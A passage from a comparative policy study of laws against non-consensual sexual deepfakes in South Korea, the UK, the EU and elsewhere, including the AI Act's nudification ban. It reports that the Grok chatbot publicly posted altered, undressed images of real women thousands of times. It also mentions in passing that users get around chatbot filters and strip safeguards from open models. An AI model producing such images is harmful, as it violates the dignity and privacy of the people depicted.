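There is little sign that South Korean lawmakers borrowed their bills from abroad. News reports present the bills as a response to the Telegram scandal and to gaps in Korean law, and their model was mostly domestic. Korea already punished people for possessing secretly filmed sexual footage, and several bills extended that rule to fakes. BizHanKook's *Flash in the pan when incidents hit, copy-paste content* reported complaints that fakes carried lighter sentences than secretly filmed footage. It also quoted critics who called the bills "copy-paste". Similar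 texts don't necessarily show borrowing between countries, because one legislature can produce dozens of near-identical bills in a week with no foreign government involved.

When Korean politicians compared their country with others, they compared numbers of victims rather than laws. At a cross-party forum in September 2024, Choi Min-hee, chair of the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee, cited a survey in which about 53 percent of the victims of deepfake pornography worldwide were Korean (The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Unite After a Long Time*). *No more torture by hope, please*, a column by Chun, the international news editor of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, did hold up a foreign law as an example. This was the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that had just passed the US Senate and would let victims sue. The Assembly instead chose longer prison sentences and wider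 criminal offences, so the column probably had little influence on lawmakers.

The most unusual part of the Korean law, its ban on watching, also has no obvious foreign source. In Bailie's summary of the law in more than a dozen jurisdictions, the Netherlands punishes possession and Florida punishes possession with intent to promote the image, but only South Korea punishes watching. This doesn't rule out borrowing, because the committee's minutes could contain foreign precedents that the newspapers did not report. But a national scandal, a domestic model and a 38-day timetable are enough to explain the law without borrowing.

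Korea's influence abroad is easier to find. Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese campaign group, reported on a study visit to Korea to examine its rules on digital sexual violence. If Japan eventually adopts a similar law without a scandal on the Korean scale, its law will be a much more likely case of borrowing than Korea's.

### What happened after the law changed

Police started a crackdown on 28 August 2024, before the new law existed. Reports rose from 1.85 a day to 6.98, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Teenagers made up 81 percent of the 573 suspects from January to November 2024, according to the same article. Of those suspects, 94 were under 14 and so too young for criminal punishment.

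The table shows how the figures changed. The first row comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Increase in Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, the second from *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*, the third from The Korea Herald, and the last from 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

| Period | Deepfake sex-crime cases | Suspects | Teenagers' share of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
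| January to July 2024 | 297 | 178 | 74% |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | not given | 963 | 69% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | about 1,450 | 62% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 1,168 | not given | 59% |

The early rise is weak evidence of how common the abuse was, because more victims were coming forward, police were looking harder, and the law now covered more conduct. Police cited the broader law as one reason for the increase in arrests. It may also help explain the falling share of teenagers. In one case 김 describes, police arrested a man in his twenties who sold made-to-order deepfakes, along with 112 customers who had sent him photographs of their victims.

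Police recorded 1,176 cases from January to October 2026, down from 1,603 in the same months of 2025, and attribute the fall to tougher punishment and a government-wide response. These figures must come from a slightly different count than the table's, because the ten-month total for 2026 is higher than the total for the longer period in the table's last row, but both series fell by about a quarter.

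But another official count went up. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reported that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos had come before the media regulator for review by August 2026, already more than in all of 2025. The two counts can diverge because one offender can make hundreds of videos, and many videos are on foreign sites where Korean police have no suspect to arrest. Foreign platforms answered only 58 percent of Korean police requests for data, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Overseas sites also rarely comply with removal requests, so the regulator asks Korean internet providers to block them. Other governments would therefore have trouble telling whether Korea's law reduced the abuse overall or mainly the part that Korean police can reach.

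### The Grok incident

Korea's scandal hit one country. The Grok incident comes closer to an experiment because one company's product caused the same outcry in many countries within days.

In late December 2025, users of X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or less. Grok posted the altered picture publicly under the original, and according to Ding and colleagues, it did so thousands of times. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users (Fortune, 2026), and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

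Governments had started to react well before that. The table mostly follows *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), but the dates of Malaysia's notices come from Fortune.

| January 2026 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | France | Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation |
| 3 | India | IT ministry sends X a formal notice |
| 3 | Malaysia | Communications regulator sends X a notice, and xAI another on the 8th |
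| 5 | United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom demands an explanation, then opens a formal investigation on the 12th |
| 8 | European Commission | Orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 10 | Indonesia | Blocks Grok temporarily |
| 11 | Malaysia | Restricts access to Grok, then announces legal action on the 13th |
| 14 | California | Governor calls on the attorney general to investigate xAI |
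| 15 | Canada | Privacy commissioner widens an investigation of X to include xAI |

Australia's online safety regulator was also investigating. The OECD's *Grok AI Blocked and Restricted After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that South Korea scrutinised the chatbot too. No US federal regulator had responded officially by mid-January, although Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, said the images clearly violated it.

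France, India, Malaysia and the United Kingdom acted within four days of one another. They have different legal systems and different relations with X, and none had time to see whether the others' actions worked. A common shock explains this cluster far better than learning does.

The shock explains when governments acted, but not what they did. Every action in the table relied on existing powers. India's notice cited an act from 2000 and rules from 2021, Malaysia's regulator cited the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, and Ofcom used the Online Safety Act. *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) describes the episode as a global stress test in which national laws shaped each country's approach. Officials also disagreed about who was to blame. Ireland's communications minister said responsibility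 lay with Grok's users rather than with X, which the Irish Examiner called a break with his government colleagues.

The two blocks raise Galton's problem again on a small scale. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed one day later. Malaysia may have been imitating its neighbour, but it could well have reached the same decision alone. It had already sent two notices and found the replies inadequate, and Fortune points out that both countries have strict rules against online pornography. Indonesia's example may also have made the step easier, or brought it forward by a few days. The dates fit all of these explanations, but a record of what Malaysian officials discussed on 10 January could probably show which is right.

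### Laws already on the way

Some laws that arrived after January 2026 were written before the incident, so their timing doesn't show that it caused them. England's creation offence took effect on 6 February 2026, less than a month after Ofcom opened its investigation, but Parliament had passed it in June 2025. The incident could at most have affected the starting date. Canada's AI minister responded to the outcry by pointing to Bill C-16, which proposed to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime. The government had introduced that bill in December, before the images flooded X. By August 2026, according to Bailie, Canadian law covered sexual deepfakes, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The outcry may have helped the bill pass.

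The same is true of the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. All these texts deal mainly with the people who make or share images, as laws drafted before the incident generally did.

The EU's later ban on AI systems that produce such images is the likeliest example of a law that the Grok incident started. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since campaigners had been asking governments to ban nudification tools before anyone used Grok this way. Comparing drafts from before and after January 2026 would show whether the incident put the ban on the agenda or only won it more votes.

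## Learning from other countries: the United Kingdom

British legislators read about foreign laws on synthetic intimate imagery while writing their own, and parliamentary papers record some of what they read. This makes the UK a good place to look for evidence of learning, since there was little sign of it in South Korea or in the first reactions to Grok. But a legislature can learn how to write such a law without learning whether it works.

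### Results, wording and example

Braun and Gilardi's model of the decision, in which a government changes its law when nU_j − mU_i > C/p, helps to separate the things a government can take from abroad. Each would change a different number:

- Evidence about results changes n, the expected effectiveness of the new law.
- A foreign text to work from lowers C, the cost of changing.
- Emulation raises U_j, the payoff from having the law.

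What officials cite can help distinguish learning from emulation. A minister who says that abuse fell after the Australian state of Victoria changed its law is claiming to have learned from results. A minister who points out that Victoria's definition covers still images, while the law Texas passed in 2023 covers only videos, is learning about wording. One who says only that Victoria and Texas already have such a law is arguing for emulation. Politicians can cite any of these to defend a decision they have already made, so a citation is better evidence if the bill changed afterwards.

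Some results are also much more informative than others. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a creation offence reduces abuse, and then hears of a first conviction abroad. Most countries would probably convict somebody within a few years whether or not the law deterred anyone else. If the chance of a conviction is 90 percent either way, the minister should still be at 50 percent. A fall in the share of women who tell a survey that somebody has made such an image of them would be more useful. If the chance of seeing that fall is 70 percent when the law works and 20 percent when it doesn't, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of:

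(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.78

These percentages are made up, but most of the foreign evidence that existed when the UK legislated was more like the conviction than the survey.

### How England and Wales got a creation offence

The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published its recommendations on intimate images in July 2022. It called the existing laws inconsistent and said they rested on "a narrow set of motivations", according to PoliticsHome's *Reforms to protect victims of intimate image abuse*. It recommended a basic offence of sharing intimate images without consent, whatever the motive, and wanted the law to cover sharing fakes. The Online Safety Act 2023 created such an offence, but making a fake without sharing it was still not a crime.

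Alex Norris, then an opposition Labour MP, tried to close this gap with an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill. The Conservative government rejected it and then promised its own (Norris, 2024, *Win in campaign against deepfake pornography*). The justice minister Laura Farris proposed the government's amendment in the Commons on 15 May 2024, according to the debate record in Streetguide's *Criminal Justice Bill* (2024). The bill lapsed two weeks later, when Parliament dissolved for a general election.

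Labour won the election on a manifesto that promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but the first bill to do so in the new Parliament came from Baroness Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords. LBC reported that it proposed a fine, up to six months in prison, or both, and would have let courts order offenders to delete the images. Ministers declined to support it, and the Revenge Porn Helpline's *If Not Now, When?* (2024) describes campaigners in the public gallery as angry and disbelieving. Six weeks later, the government proposed its own creation offence for a separate bill on data.

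| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2024 | Owen introduces her bill in the Lords |
| 13 December 2024 | Government declines to back it at second reading |
| 22 January 2025 | Government tables a creation offence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill |
| 7 February 2025 | Owen's bill has its third reading in the Lords |
| 19 June 2025 | The Data (Use and Access) Act becomes law |
| 15 January 2026 | A minister signs the regulations that set the starting date |
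| 6 February 2026 | The creation and requesting offences take effect |

The dates for Owen's bill come from UK Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* (2024), and the January amendments from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill* gives the date of Royal Assent.

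The offence changed before it became law. The Conservative government's version of April 2024 required prosecutors to prove a motive, either sexual gratification or causing distress, but the final Act does not. Owen's bill had depended on consent alone, and at its third reading the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that at least some of its substance was now in the government's bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). The Act's wording also drew on earlier UK texts. Farris's clause and the January 2025 amendments both dealt with a "purported sexual image". The Act changed this to "purported intimate image" and took its definition of an intimate state from the sharing offence that Parliament had passed in 2023.

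The government then set no starting date for seven months. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025) records that in July 2025 the government said only that the offence would start "in due course". The minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) the day after X announced that Grok would stop undressing real people. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by a British law firm, attributes the timing to the Grok controversy, which seems right. So a common shock brought forward the start date of an existing law.

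### What the creation offence covers

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a purported intimate image of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that the person depicted consents. A court considers all the circumstances when judging whether a belief was reasonable, including anything the maker did to find out whether that person consented. A man who assumed a colleague wouldn't mind, but never asked her, would probably struggle to show that his belief was reasonable.

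The Act excludes alterations that reveal nothing new. For example, brightening a genuine nude photograph does not create a purported intimate image, but removing the clothes from a beach photograph does. A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse", which the Act does not define. The government must publish a review of how this defence works within two years of the starting date, by early February 2028.

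The requesting offence covers requests made to one person and requests posted for anyone to see, and accepting someone's offer to make an image counts as a request. It also covers asking for a particular detail in an image, such as how the victim should look. Owen took the idea from the case of a British woman who uses the name Jodie, according to UKTN's *Traumatising deepfake AI porn must be banned says Baroness Owen* (2024). Someone had posted Jodie's Instagram photographs on Reddit and asked others to turn them into sexual images. Owen argued that a ban on creation alone would let people in Britain get the images made by strangers in countries with no such law.

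Only magistrates' courts can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is currently six months. Prosecutors can start a case up to three years after the offence, as long as they act within six months of having enough evidence. The usual limit in magistrates' courts is six months from the offence, which would often have expired before a victim found the image. If British drafters borrowed from the foreign laws that British campaigners held up as examples, they did not copy the longer maximum sentences, which Bailie gives as three years in Victoria, one year in the Netherlands and seven years in South Korea.

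### The tool offence and the 48-hour duty

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026 and added two further rules, both in force since 29 June.

The UK's supplier rule also applies to anyone who adapts a generator of fake intimate images or offers to supply one. A generator can be any "thing", which under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes programs and online services. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier was providing the thing to generate such images, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the supplier intended. A supplier who relies on the defence of reasonable steps has to prove it. Managers who consent to or connive in a company's offence are also guilty. British people and companies can commit the offence abroad. An internet host that stores such a tool for a user is not liable if it did not know about the tool and removes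 it promptly after finding out.

The drafters could have written this offence without reading any foreign law, because it has an obvious model in the same Act. An earlier section bans generators of child sexual abuse images in nearly the same words, with the same definition of a "thing" and the same exceptions for internet providers. The child version is stricter, with a five-year maximum, a ban on possession and no defence of reasonable steps, but ministers had not brought it into force when the adult version took effect. When the Commons considered the adult version, the government presented it as a step beyond existing British offences of creating and sharing images, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

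The takedown duty looks more like an idea borrowed from abroad. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* reported that Keir Starmer, the prime minister, announced it on 18 February 2026. Platforms must have systems designed to remove a reported image within 48 hours, along with any copies they identify as the same or substantially the same. Search engines have the same time to stop showing it. A provider can refuse if it considers that the image does not break the sharing law, or that the person reporting it is neither the victim nor someone acting for the victim. A provider commits a crime if, without a reasonable excuse, it ignores an Ofcom order to fix a failure to deal with intimate images.

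The American TAKE IT DOWN Act had set the same 48-hour limit nine months before Starmer's announcement. Under both laws, the person reporting an image also gives contact details and a statement of good faith. Britain may have copied these rules, though 48 hours is a natural round number and American copyright complaints have long needed similar details. If ministers did copy the time limit, they did so before there were any results to learn from, because American platforms had until May 2026 to comply.

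### What British legislators read about foreign laws

The clearest evidence that the UK debate drew on other countries' laws is a November 2024 briefing for peers on Owen's bill by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University. McGlynn listed Victoria, Texas, South Korea and the Netherlands as places that had criminalised creating sexual deepfakes, and noted a Danish proposal from the month before. McGlynn also worked closely with Owen to develop the bill, according to *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law* (McGlynn, 2025).

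McGlynn's comments on these laws are mostly about their wording. Victoria's statute clarifies its scope with an example in which someone puts another person's face onto a photograph of a naked person. The Texas law required an intent to deceive, which McGlynn thought might exclude crude fakes or let a defendant say he meant the video as a joke or art. It also covered only videos, and neither law covered people who ask others to make an image.

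The British Act has none of these gaps, since it covers still images and requests and requires no intent to deceive. Each of these choices has a domestic explanation, so the Act is not clear evidence that Parliament learned from Texas's mistakes. The 2023 sharing offence already covered photographs and required no particular motive, and the requesting offence came from Jodie's case. The foreign laws may still have confirmed these choices or helped Owen defend them. Parliament did not adopt "sexual digital forgeries", a term from American bills that McGlynn had recommended.

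The briefing contained much less evidence about results. The only court outcome it cited from abroad was from November 2023, when a Dutch court applied a general law on sexual images to a deepfake for the first time and sentenced the man who had made and distributed it to 180 hours of community service. McGlynn also cited a survey of people who admitted to image-based sexual abuse, most of whom said that criminal penalties would have been the best deterrent. That is some reason to expect a law to work, but people who have already offended may be poor judges of what would have stopped them.

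The briefing's best example of learning from results came from England. McGlynn argued that having to prove a motive had discouraged police from investigating cases under the older law on sharing sexual images, so a creation offence should not repeat the requirement. The government could then write a different rule based on how its own law had worked, rather than on another country's results.

The government heard about foreign models by other routes too. McGlynn and Davies-Jones gave evidence at the same sitting of a Commons committee on 20 November 2024, according to the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024). The committee later called for a public body "akin to" Australia's eSafety Commission, which would act for victims and seek court orders against websites, New Law Journal reported. It also wanted to make possession a crime, as South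 Korea and the Netherlands had. Foreign examples were evidently not enough to persuade ministers, who rejected many of the committee's proposals in May 2025, including the one on possession, according to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown* (2025). Ministers also refused to extend the time limits for prosecution. The 2026 Act later extended them, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet lists no general offence of possessing intimate images of adults.

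Governments also talk to each other directly. In December 2025 eleven of them, including the UK, South Korea and Australia, signed a joint statement on intimate image abuse through the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse (2025). Such contact makes it easier to borrow laws, but the UK had passed its creation offence six months before the statement.

### Scotland and Northern Ireland

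Scotland makes its own criminal law. Its offence of disclosing intimate images, created by a 2016 Act, also covers images that only appear to show a person in an intimate situation. The Scottish Government's *Improving protections in the justice system for women and girls* explains that the drafters chose this approach to include digitally manipulated pictures. The offence has been in use since 2017, two years before Virginia acted, but it requires an intent to cause fear, alarm or distress, or recklessness about doing so. England and Wales took almost seven more years, until January 2024, to do something similar. Having a working example next door, in the same language, clearly isn't enough to make a government copy it.

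Borrowing later went the other way, from England to Scotland. In early 2026, soon after the Grok incident, the Scottish Government proposed offences of creating and requesting fake intimate images. It said the approach in the 2025 Act would inform the offences, and its proposals follow that Act almost word for word, including an odd provision about asking that an image "includes or excludes something in particular". This is direct proof of borrowing, but only of wording, because the English offences had barely started and there were no results to report.

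Scotland's proposed supplier rule differs from England's. It would cover only tools designed "solely or principally" to generate intimate images, according to the Scottish Government's consultation *Protections in the justice system for women and girls*, which closed on 31 August 2026. A general-purpose chatbot that undresses people in images on request would probably fall outside that rule, but the English test might cover it.

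Northern Ireland had no law against making or sharing sexual deepfakes of adults when its Department of Justice began a consultation in July 2025 (*Have your say proposed new law sexually explicit deepfake images*). The department first planned to add the new offences to one bill, then moved them to a sentencing bill. In May 2026 the Assembly's Committee for Justice warned that the amendment might fall outside that bill's scope (*Deepfake Amendment*, 2026). The delay seems to have come from finding a suitable bill rather than from waiting to see how other countries' laws worked.

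Bailie's survey of foreign offences reached Assembly members on 28 August, ten months after the consultation closed and with the amendment still pending. It came too late to shape the original proposals, but members could still use it to compare the department's plan with laws elsewhere. Its executive summary would help them draft such a law because it gives the scope of each country's offences and the maximum sentences. It gives no figures for convictions or changes in abuse, so members who read only the summary would have almost no basis for judging whether the law would work.

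### Whether the laws work

Prosecutions are the easiest result to observe, but there have been few. Australia passed a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes in 2024 and sentenced the first person under it in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). He had used AI to turn a teenage girl's graduation photograph into pornography. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reported that the court sentenced him to two years and three months but did not send him to prison immediately. The judge found "no malicious motive", so a law that required an intent to cause distress might have missed him. The case is evidence for leaving motive out of such laws, but it doesn't show whether they deter anyone.

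No total for convictions under the creation offence in England and Wales seems to be public yet, and police figures there are a poor baseline for measuring change. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded over three years. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones pointed to a count of threats to share intimate photographs or films, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). That count also includes threats to share real images. Scotland's 770 recorded offences for 2024–25 also cover both real and fabricated images. The tool offence is even newer, and the Home Office's police guidance on it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared only in October.

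The best evidence of a deterrent effect in Britain concerns websites. After the government proposed a creation offence in April 2024, the largest deepfake site and a nudification app blocked visitors from the UK, according to McGlynn's briefing. The timing suggests that the threat of a law changed the behaviour of at least two suppliers while making the images was still legal. But users can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and nobody seems to have measured whether people in Britain made fewer images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, a 2026 paper, reports a more pessimistic finding, as its title states. In South Korea, which has the longest series of police figures, official counts conflict on whether the problem has shrunk.

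The foreign evidence was therefore enough to show how to write these laws, but not whether they reduce abuse. The British government is still collecting basic facts. On 2 December 2026, ten months after the creation offence took effect, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how common the online abuse of women through images is, including images altered with AI (*Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026).

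Legislators may reasonably reply that they didn't need results. McGlynn's main argument for a creation offence was that the criminal law should condemn a serious wrong even if it is hard to enforce, and Denmark's government likewise wanted to send "a clear signal". On this view, a creation offence is justified even if it deters few people, so waiting for foreign statistics would have been a mistake. This is probably why the UK did not wait, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly governments adopt rules that they can justify only by their effects.

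The argument is weaker for the 48-hour duty, which is worth having only if platforms remove images faster than before. No government appears to have published removal times under such a duty. Ofcom plans to report in the second quarter of 2027 on what online services are doing to protect women and girls, according to its *A Safer Life Online for Women and Girls report*. If the 2027 report includes removal times, governments still considering a 48-hour limit will have results to learn from, which the UK did not.

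## Pressure between levels of government: the European Union and the US Congress

EU law can oblige member states to legislate, whereas British ministers could ignore any foreign law they read about. Lower levels of government can also put pressure on higher ones, as when the US Congress takes up a policy that many states already have.

### Downward and upward pressure

A higher level of government puts the most pressure on lower levels when it makes binding law, which the EU does mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state from a set date, like a national statute. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve by a deadline through its own law. A higher level can also apply weaker pressure, such as by setting an example or offering money.

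Lower governments can't legally compel a higher one to act, but they can show that a policy is popular, supply wording for it, or create a patchwork of rules that companies want the higher level to make uniform. In an earlier study of antismoking rules, *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden described a snowball effect, in which city rules build support for a state rule, and a pressure-valve effect, in which city rules satisfy the people who would otherwise have lobbied the state. City rules could help or hinder a state law, depending on how professional the legislature was and how strong the state's health lobby was.

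A law passed under a binding duty is poor evidence of persuasion. Suppose five EU countries ban something on their own initiative, a directive then orders all 27 to ban it, and the other 22 comply. A chart would show 27 adoptions, most of them shortly before the deadline, but only six decisions would have been voluntary, five by national parliaments and one by the EU. An event history analysis of EU and non-EU countries could also produce a positive estimate of neighbours' influence even if no government had looked at another's law, because the 22 would all have acted after some of their neighbours.

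Ministers from the member states vote on EU laws in the Council, and a government may support a directive because it will bind the others, so "coercion" is too simple a description. A country's own preferences are easier to infer from what it did before the duty existed, or beyond what the duty requires, than from its compliance.

### The 2024 directive

The EU adopted Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, on 14 May 2024. For fabricated images, Article 5 requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally does all of the following:

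- produces, manipulates or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities
- then makes it accessible to the public online
- does so without that person's consent, in a way that is "likely to cause serious harm" to them

States must also punish threats to do this in order to coerce someone. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison, and the deadline for national laws is 14 June 2027.

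The harm threshold concerns the likely effect of the image rather than the motive for sharing it, so a man who says he shared a deepfake out of admiration has no automatic defence. But prosecutors still have to show that serious harm was likely, which the basic English sharing offence does not require.

The duty is narrow in other ways. It does not cover someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it, and it probably doesn't cover someone who sends one to a single friend. It may also exclude typical nudification output, such as a fake picture of a woman standing naked, because the clause on fabricated material mentions only sexually explicit activities, while the clause on real images also mentions intimate parts. Member states can close all these gaps, since the directive only sets a minimum.

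The EU could impose this much partly because its treaties let it set minimum rules on "computer crime". The Commission, which drafts EU laws, had also proposed a common definition of rape based on lack of consent. Several governments, including France and Germany, objected that the EU had no power to legislate on that, and the final text omitted the definition. The EU's pressure on its members therefore depends on what enough national governments will accept.

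### Member states that acted before they had to

Some member states already had laws that went at least as far as the directive. The Dutch, Irish and Danish entries in the table come from Bailie's survey.

| Country | Law | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to one year for producing or possessing a sexual image without consent, up to two for distributing it | Before the directive |
| Ireland | Up to seven years for sharing an intimate image, real or fake, with intent to cause harm or recklessness about it | Before the directive |
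| France | Up to three years for sharing a sexual deepfake online | A week after the EU adopted the directive |
| Italy | One to five years for sharing AI deepfakes that cause unjust harm, sexual or not | September 2025, before the deadline |
| Denmark | Proposed rights over one's own voice and likeness | Not bound by the directive |

The Dutch and Irish laws are clearly voluntary. France's is harder to classify because its government introduced the bill in 2023, before the EU agreed on the directive but after the Commission published its proposal in March 2022. A government that expects a duty may act early to save itself trouble, which is still a response to pressure from the EU. The directive cannot fully explain Italy's law, because that law covers non-sexual deepfakes, which the directive does not mention.

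Denmark is the most useful case because its opt-out from EU criminal law exempts it from the June 2027 deadline. Its government has prepared changes to copyright law that would give people more control over AI-generated copies of their voices and images. Unlike a criminal offence, these changes would give the person depicted a right they could enforce, whether or not the image was sexual. Bailie notes a continuing debate about whether copyright is the right framework and whether the new rights are needed.

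Danish ministers said in 2025 that they would promote the idea to other EU governments. Using copyright law this way is unusual and no EU duty requires it, so a similar law elsewhere would be good evidence of borrowing from Denmark.

### How a ban on nudification tools got into the AI Act

The EU's second measure is a ban on the tools in the AI Act, its broad law on artificial intelligence. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the Commission had proposed to simplify the Act, added the ban and delayed some of the Act's other duties.

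| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, without a ban on nudification tools |
| January 2026 | Governments react to the Grok incident |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position |
| 26 March 2026 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a deal that includes the ban |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the final text |
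| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The March dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the deal. Parliament and the Council each added a ban to its own version of the bill, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Both limited the ban to systems without adequate safeguards.

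The drafts therefore suggest that lawmakers added the ban to this bill because of the Grok incident. The Commission's November text had nothing on the subject, and four months later both bodies that could amend it had added a ban. Belgium's digital minister supported what people in Brussels called the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

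However, demand for a ban predated the incident. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament and describes years of scandals over nudification apps. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish member Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus.

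Timing also helped. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, so members who wanted a ban would normally have had to persuade it to propose one. In January 2026, however, a bill amending the AI Act was already open. If the scandal had come two years later, it might have led to investigations, as it did in most countries, but no quick change in the law.

Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Those in favor made up 65 percent of the members who took part. The result is weak evidence of support for the ban itself, because members voted on the whole package, and one who supported the ban could have abstained out of dislike for the delays.

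### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

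The exception for consent requires the "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" of the person depicted to that particular image. The wording comes from EU data protection law and sets a stricter standard than the English creation offence, under which a reasonable belief in consent is enough. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images must distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect proof of consent from the person shown. A box in which the user ticks "I have permission" would probably fail this test.

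For companies that provide an AI system, the ban applies in two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a typical nudification app.
- Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A general-purpose chatbot can therefore be illegal even if its maker never intended it to be used to undress people in images. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Providers must also correct misuse that people report to them.

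The law is unclear about how well the safeguards must work. The ban requires measures that "reliably prevent" the images, but the preamble accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If a chatbot received a million such requests a day and refused 99.9 percent of them, it would still produce 1,000 images a day. Köver points out that users can already bypass OpenAI's and Google's filters, so regulators will soon have to decide what counts as adequate.

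Open models raise a related problem because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that holding developers liable for every misuse would hurt open research and favour large companies. Köver explains that the new rules address this by treating a deliberately modified model as a new system and holding the person who modified it responsible. This could apply to the thousands of retrained "deepfake" variants that hobbyists have uploaded, but their makers would be hard to find.

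The ban may not cover much of what Grok produced. The preamble excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", and many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis. A tool that only put people in swimwear would probably stay legal under the ban, although the ban would cover the more revealing pictures.

The ban also largely leaves out people who use these tools at home. It covers use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager uses one of these tools to make a nude image of a classmate, national criminal law therefore applies instead. EU law still doesn't require any country to punish a private person for creating such an image, because the 2024 directive covers only images that someone makes public.

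EU lawmakers argued in the preamble that the ban is a justified interference with free expression. They reasoned that it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, does not apply when those people consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose systems. The ban does not cover cartoons, medical imaging, or clothes-fitting apps that do not expose anyone without consent.

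### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification app that takes in €1 million a year risks at most €70,000. The fines are a much stronger deterrent for general-purpose AI companies than for the small businesses that specialise in this abuse, although authorities can also order a product off the market.

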